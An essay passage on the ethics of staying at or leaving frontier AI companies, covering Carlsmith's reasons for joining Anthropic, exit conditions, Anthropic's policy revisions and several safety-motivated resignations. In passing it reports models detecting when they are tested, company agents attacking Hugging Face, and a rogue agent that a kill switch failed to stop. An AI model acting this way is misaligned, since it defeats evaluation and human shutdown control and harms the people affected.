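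The answer changes if an employee's work also protects the people it endangers. The safety researcher in the earlier example lowers the risk by 10 in a million each year, while the extra speed she gives her company raises it by 2 in a million. Her work makes everyone safer by 8 in a million, so nobody has much reason to complain about her, though they may still complain about the company. Her colleague who trains models and donates millions to fight malaria can't defend his work this way, because many of the people he endangers will never benefit from his donations, and saving one person's life doesn't give him permission to risk another's.

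The safety researcher's defence depends on evidence, though. Nearly every job at an AI company may prevent harm, including many that mostly make models stronger. The people at risk would reasonably want someone other than her and her employer to check that the 10 is really larger than the 2. They might also prefer governments to make the whole project safer, which would protect them more than she can.

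### Joe Carlsmith's defence

Joe Carlsmith accepts most of the case against AI companies but joined Anthropic in late 2025, and he explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He was going to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave, and Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* describes him as working on it.

Carlsmith says the technology AI companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic itself could play an important role in that, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility directly. He believes no company has an adequate plan, and the best one he knows is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem for us. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify building superintelligence with today's understanding. The only viable justification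 he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway.

His case for joining has several parts:

- He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on balance, for much the same reasons that the company gives for staying at the front.
- His choice doesn't depend entirely on that. An employee of a harmful organisation will tend to make it stronger at whatever it does, but she can outweigh this if her own work pushes in a good direction.
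- The particular job suits his background, and he thinks he could do it better at Anthropic than elsewhere.
- He arranged to write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Anthropic must approve only what he writes about his work there.

He also gives arguments against his decision to join. Most of the extinction risk may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, and he would add to that concentration. He is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He says that if he concludes he made a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave.

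Carlsmith rejects an argument, based on the prisoner's dilemma, that Anthropic should act as it wants every developer to act, and therefore stop. He answers that some developers plan to push ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't be part of a common policy. This is a fair reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't excuse a company that could slow down with others and doesn't try.

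One reader of the essay reasonably asked why someone who would help judge Claude's behaviour should hold shares that might lose value if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He accepted the shares for the time being, citing donations as well as his own freedom, security and family, and said he might give them up later. His answer is unusually honest, but the conflict remains while he does the work.

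Another commenter quoted the essay's claim that no company is in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there is scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and "strong public buy-in". Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of ban but wanted to think more about what public support a safe technology should need. His hesitation is understandable, since a majority can be wrong about a harmless invention. But by his own account superintelligence isn't safe, and the companies don't have the public's consent.

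A third reader asked what would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. That is sensible, but a company could use the same answer to continue forever if it never expected a pause to achieve anything.

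The hardest problem for Carlsmith's defence is how far it extends. He judges each worker by what that worker adds. If every safety researcher, policy adviser and model tester passes that test, a company can fill many of its posts with people who are each justified in working there and still do something that Carlsmith thinks a wiser world would forbid. He would probably answer that the company would do it without them, and do it worse. That is plausible for his own role. His essay offers much less support to a pretraining engineer, even one who shares all of his fears, because her work mostly makes the models stronger.

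### How much a duty to leave can demand

Carlsmith wrote that he planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave, but not everybody can do that. If Ruth's work is wrong, what she would lose by stopping may excuse her, meaning that she does wrong but doesn't deserve blame, or it may merely explain why she stays. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, because he doesn't act voluntarily. The threat of losing a job is rarely as coercive as a gun, and their account treats an engineer who builds an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as complicit.

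In English criminal law, duress is a defence only if someone threatens death or serious injury, and it is never a defence to murder. The rule reflects a common belief that we may not harm others just to avoid a financial loss, however large. It would still be absurd to judge Ruth's tiny addition to a risk as murder.

A large personal loss can excuse not helping someone more easily than it can excuse harming them. Most people would say that you don't have to sell your house to save a stranger, but that you may not kill a stranger to keep it. The same distinction applies to two employees who would each give up $10.8 million by leaving. If one is a safety researcher whose work already makes people safer, and she could do only slightly more good at a charity, the loss is enough reason for her to stay. If the other is an engineer whose work adds to the danger, the loss is at most a reason for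 her to look for a way to stop that costs less, such as a transfer.

Ruth has a much better excuse than the engineer, because by leaving she would risk losing things people need for a decent life. But the excuse holds only while she has no way to stop taking part that would harm her less, and only if she is looking for one. It doesn't cover volunteering for a project that makes the danger worse. If she still gives the same reason three years later, after saving a good deal and never applying for another job, it explains why she stays but no longer excuses her.

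Employees also create some of the hardships they would face by leaving. Suppose an engineer decides that her work is wrong and then buys a house that she can afford only by staying. The house may explain why she finds it so hard to leave, but it would be strange if buying it weakened her duty to do so. The scientists at Los Alamos who feared for their careers faced a real harm that they hadn't created, but even that seems a weak excuse for building a bomb they thought the project should abandon.

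A training run is equally dangerous whether the engineer earns $80,000 or $3 million, but high pay raises what we can reasonably ask of her once it has become savings, because she can then afford to leave. A new employee with a large salary and larger debts isn't in that position yet. Someone who has grown rich from a risk that other people bear also owes them more than a colleague on ordinary pay does. She could meet some of that obligation by funding independent safety work or by using her financial security to speak openly, but that wouldn't justify continuing the work.

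High pay is evidence that an employee is hard to replace. Companies rarely offer millions to people they could easily replace, so an engineer with such an offer who says both that she can't give up the money and that her leaving would change nothing should doubt at least the second claim. A recruiter on an ordinary salary can make both claims more credibly.

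## Deciding when and how to leave

An employee may accept that she should leave if her company becomes reckless enough, and still fail to notice when it does. Suppose that when Ruth joined, her company launched a model only if its monitoring missed at most 5% of the bad behaviour in a standard set of tests. Before each later launch, managers worried about a rival raise this limit by a quarter. The first increase, to 6.25%, hardly seems worth resigning over, and neither does the next. After eight increases the limit is 29.8%, roughly the rate of 12 misses in 40 tests that now alarms her.

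She would probably have turned the job down if the company had proposed 30% at her interview. She went along with it because she compared each launch with the one before. If she had written down a limit of 10% in her first week, the fourth of those launches, at 12.2%, would have exceeded it.

### Conditions that can be checked

"I'll leave if safety stops being a priority" is almost useless as a condition, because a company can always point to something it is doing for safety. A better one names an event she will be able to observe and what she will do about it, with a deadline. Ruth could write:

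- If the company puts a model into wide use while monitoring misses more than 10% of the standard tests, I ask for a transfer within two weeks. If I don't have one within three months, I resign.
- If managers skip a test that the safety framework required on the day I joined, I file a formal report. If they launch without the test, I resign.
- If the company dismisses someone who raised a concern, and won't show its reasons to an independent reviewer, I stop relying on internal channels and see a lawyer.
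- If I lose access to the results these conditions depend on and get no good explanation within 30 days, I act as if the limit had been crossed.
- On 1 June I reread this list with a friend outside the company, whatever has happened.

A run of tests can exceed a numerical limit by chance. If the true miss rate is 8%, a run of 40 tests will still exceed a 10% limit about one time in five. Ruth could cut false alarms to about one in 20 by requiring two separate runs to exceed the limit.

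She may also learn something that makes a condition wrong, such as that the standard tests are much harsher than actual use of the model. She needs to be able to amend the list, but not whenever it becomes inconvenient. One workable rule is that she may change a condition only for a reason she couldn't have given when she wrote it, and never in the month after the company has crossed it. She couldn't change one because a rival is close behind, for example, since she knew about the rivals when she took the job.

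### When the company moves its own threshold

Anthropic faced a similar question when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

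Anthropic gave several reasons. One executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A board member preferred flexible responses over a single trigger that bound the company in advance. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules for outside reviewers.

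Outside review is a gain, and pausing alone might well have handed the lead to a less careful developer. But Anthropic could already have made the argument about competitors when it made the pledge in September 2023, since OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 for six months. That argument would fail Ruth's rule for amendments. However, Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, so an employee who joined because she thought the pledge was unconditional had misread it.

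If the pledge was her main reason for joining, she lost that reason in February and should have reconsidered whether to stay. But the change of wording didn't make any model more dangerous that day, and the company delayed a frontier training run later in the year even though no pledge required it. Someone who left because she was sure the company would never slow down again would have been wrong. A voluntary delay is still a poor substitute for the pledge, because management can end it whenever it likes. California's protection for staff who report that a company broke its framework also doesn't cover a promise the company has already removed.

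She would do better to copy the old threshold into her own list than to treat the company's edit as her trigger. She then acts if a model reaches that threshold without the safeguards the company once promised, even if the company is complying with its current policy. The edit itself should start a review with a deadline of, say, a month, in which she asks what the company may now do that it couldn't before, whether it plans to, and who could stop it.

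Anthropic lists four more versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026, which makes five in 134 days. The number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became looser or stricter. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them, so staff can check each change. But Ruth was misled by comparing each version only with the one before it, so she should also compare the newest version with the one in force when she joined.

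### Leaving now or in a year

How long an employee can wait depends on when she expects dangerous AI. Some insiders expect it very soon. Jacob Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Financial Express reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether AI kills everyone.

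Suppose dangerous AI arrives in either two years or 20, and only work done before then counts. An employee who spent the whole period doing safety work outside the company would lower the risk by 20 in a million. That is 10 in a million per year if the period is two years and 1 in a million per year if it is 20, because each year of a person's work matters more when there are fewer years. A capabilities engineer who stayed at the company for the whole period would raise the risk by 10 in a million, and a safety tester who stayed would lower it by the same amount.

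Each of them also earns shares by staying for the coming year. If she sells those shares and gives the money to safety groups, this lowers the risk by 5 in a million under the long forecast. Under the short forecast it does nothing, because selling the shares and hiring people would take too long. All these figures are invented. The table adds them up.

| | Risk reduction if she leaves now, per million | If she leaves in a year |
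|---|---|---|
| **Engineer, danger in two years** | 20 | 5 |
| **Engineer, danger in 20 years** | 20 | 23.5 |
| **Tester, danger in two years** | 20 | 15 |
| **Tester, danger in 20 years** | 20 | 24.5 |

By waiting a year, the engineer loses 15 points under the short forecast and gains 3.5 under the long one. If she gives the short forecast more than a 19% chance, she should leave now. The 3.5-point gain comes entirely from her donation. If she keeps the money, her total for waiting under the long forecast falls to 18.5, slightly below the total for leaving now.

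The table treats a tester's two years as equally useful, but tests on the last model before the danger could matter far more than all the earlier ones. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that by November 2026 some unreleased models were far more capable than those the public could use. Only insiders could test such models. If the tester's second year lowered the risk by 40 in a million, staying for both years would lower it by 45 in a million overall, compared with 20 if she left now.

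Leaving in a year would then be her worst option, at 15, because she would have spent the time for campaigning for a law at the company and left before the decisive tests. But the 40 for staying assumes that the company acts on what she finds. If that is uncertain, staying beats leaving now when the chance that the company acts is above three in eight. This argument is much weaker for an engineer, who could see the same frightening results but whose daily work would bring the danger closer.

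Expecting advanced AI soon also changes how much an employee's savings matter to her. They are no use if everybody dies, but she may have to live on them if AI takes over most paid work. Someone who fears unemployment more than extinction therefore has a reason to wait for her next vesting date. She should at least use the same forecast to judge how important it is to stay and how much money she needs. An engineer can't reasonably say both that the next 18 months are too important for her to leave and that she needs the money for the 30 years after that.

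Employees who plan to leave "in a year" tend to push the date back. An employee who decides to wait should write down the date and tell someone. If she said the same thing last year, she should give her reasons for waiting much less weight.

### Quietly, by letter or in public

Someone who has chosen a date can say nothing, write to her colleagues, or tell the world.

| | What it can achieve | What it risks |
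|---|---|---|
| **Leaving quietly** | Ends her part in the work and keeps old relationships and job prospects intact | Colleagues assume she was tired or had a better offer |
| **A letter to colleagues** | Reaches the people who could act, and can refer to evidence they are allowed to see | Someone leaks it without the context, or managers treat it as disloyal |
| **Leaving in public** | Reaches legislators and future recruits, and may encourage worried colleagues to speak | She must leave out her best evidence, and reporters may distort the rest |

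Leaving quietly makes most sense for someone who has a visa application pending or plans to advise a government that values discretion. But it has little effect on what anyone else thinks, as when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. Someone who leaves quietly can still have some influence by telling her manager and the board exactly why she is going.

Of the three, only a letter shared on the company's own systems would let Ruth cite the 12 failures to people cleared to see them. She should still write every line assuming a journalist will read it.

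An employee can leave first and speak publicly later, as Shaya Zarkesh did when he quit Anthropic about three months before publishing his letter. Waiting gives the employee time to get legal advice and think away from colleagues, but her knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly. If she believes a particular launch is dangerous, three months may be too long.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

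Two researchers left on the same day, 9 February 2026, for very different reasons. Mrinank Sharma wrote a letter to his colleagues, *Why I Left Anthropic*, and then posted it publicly. In it he listed his work on why models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He also praised the company's kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions.

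His reasons were much less definite. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He named no launch, decision or manager. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which is accurate but a little unfair, because in a footnote Sharma named two internal documents he had written that discuss these pressures in more detail, one of them on transparency and accountability inside the company. He said he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevented it. His colleagues could presumably look them up.

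Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly, and the letter contains very few accusations that the company could answer. It is best read as a goodbye, as he described it, rather than as a warning, since an outsider can check almost nothing in it.

Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, guiding safety policies and helping to shape how models were built and priced, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She resigned because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She worried that OpenAI could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not object to advertising itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

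According to Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected these promises to weaken because advertising gave the company a financial reason to break them, though she didn't claim it had already broken one. Because her prediction was about specific promises, researchers can test it later by comparing answers with and without ads.

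Hitzig also suggested remedies, one of them modeled on MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store their health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. She admitted that none of her options was easy. Some employees, like Hitzig, leave over ordinary commercial harms rather than the risk of extinction.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 as a pretraining researcher. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because he believed it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he took his concerns to his managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there, but concluded that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was right.

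He resigned on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (both quoted in Nolan). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

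In an interview with Mills the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what would come, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. He said models now detect when researchers are testing them, and called this a daily fact of the work.

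Coxon left after only four months at Anthropic, before he had seen the wrongdoing he feared. That weakens his posts as evidence about the company, but it doesn't make leaving premature. If he was right that competition would force the company to cut corners, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, waiting for proof could have used up most of the time left.

He was two months short of vesting his first Anthropic shares. He would have owned them by early November, the same month the company's listing gave them a public price. By his own forecast, those two months were about an eighth of the time remaining. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which is true, but he still held equity in OpenAI. That equity probably made giving up the Anthropic shares bearable. It also gave him a financial reason to want OpenAI to prosper,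 yet his posts attacked OpenAI at least as hard as Anthropic, so greed is a poor explanation for them.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and Coxon's posts gave no example of the company putting speed ahead of safety.

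### David Robinson

Robinson left OpenAI in October. According to Financial Express, he had spent more than three years there, helped draft its safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he admitted that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché".

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. The company relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thought this was no longer adequate for models that might cause irreversible harm, and wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports, a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop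 a rogue agent.

He demanded that companies use the safety expertise of other industries, and that scientists find ways to make sure models behave well when nobody is watching before anyone builds much stronger ones. The second demand could be a strict condition for a pause, depending on how much proof he would want. "Culture" is harder to assess because an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI has too much "unimpeded optimism", though someone who has written 12 safety reports is better placed to judge than most.

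Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's answer that it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring models in real time. OpenAI added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both that year, so this is a fair answer to anyone who says it never slows down. But Robinson complained that OpenAI waits for something to go wrong before acting, and several of those pauses followed incidents.

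He also thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible. There were twelve launches in about three years, or roughly one every three months, which left little time between them to argue about method.

### What followed Coxon's posts

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's announcement within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Sharma's drew roughly one million in its first two days. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that Benton and Josh Engels of Google had announced their own resignations by Thursday of that week. Engels told NBC News, "There are no adults in the room."

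Politicians reacted within a day. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation, which years of hearings had failed to do.

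Coxon's post drew attention partly because concern about AI was already high. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent models before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's chief scientist had also just warned that the world was unprepared for rapid progress. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Bill, treating it as one piece of evidence among many. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them, and suggests that this anger gave the warning an audience that people who had left earlier never had.

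Coxon's effect on others is easiest to trace when they named him. Cruz was responding to his thread, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks to his claims about Anthropic. New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Her bill would give whistleblowers part of any fines recovered from AI companies. Benton and Engels may have been planning to leave anyway. Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower progress appeared four days after Coxon's posts, but it also came soon after a summer of break-ins, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the resignation influenced it.

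Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the danger. She was largely right about his posts, and his later answers weren't entirely consistent. On 13 September he told NBC that he would let the companies regulate themselves while Congress worked on longer-term rules, because he thought the companies' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. At the New York hearing, he called for "some kind of slowdown on the frontier model development". Menin, who had invited him, said that self-regulation wouldn't work.

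Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw a fairly ordinary resignation that came at a volatile time, and added that "fear sells". This may explain the size of the audience. Lichtenberg makes a similar point with research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

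A forecast with a date can be proved wrong, so critics went too far when they called such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. But "could be out of control" is vague enough to fit many outcomes. An employee who leaves and wants people to take her forecast seriously should say what she expects to happen, by when, and what would change her mind.

Publicity also distorts what people say. Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10%, and Financial Express later reported it as a warning from Anthropic. An employee planning a public exit should expect errors like this, and an audience closer to Sharma's than to Coxon's. If she would regret leaving if she reached a million readers but no new law followed, going public is not a good enough reason to leave.

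### Where leavers went

Nobody seems to have published systematic figures on where people go after leaving over safety, but the known cases vary widely, and many people stay in the industry. Fortune (2024) named eight OpenAI researchers who left in the months around Leike's resignation, and several, including John Schulman, joined Leike at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever started an AI developer, Safe Superintelligence.

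Others moved to non-profits. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop, and Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Fewer seem to have gone into government. One who did was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Hitzig became a junior fellow at Harvard, Sharma hoped to study poetry, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

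Moving to a rival addresses an employee's concern if the rival doesn't share the practice that worries her. Hitzig, for example, could have kept working on chatbots at a developer that carried no advertising. A researcher whose managers ignore test results can reasonably join a company that has delayed launches over such results, if she has checked this with people who work there.

Moving to another AI company doesn't resolve a concern about the AI race. Coxon moved to Anthropic for its openness about safety and thought his new colleagues understood the risks better, but they were still racing. Robinson called the incidents at OpenAI "typical of the industry", so he would have had trouble finding a developer that met his standard.

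Someone who moves to another company over safety concerns should write down her conditions for staying before she signs the new contract, while she has no unvested shares there to lose. She could name the practice that attracted her and a date, perhaps six months later, by which she expects to have seen it work. If the new company also has a six-month vesting cliff, she should choose a date before it.
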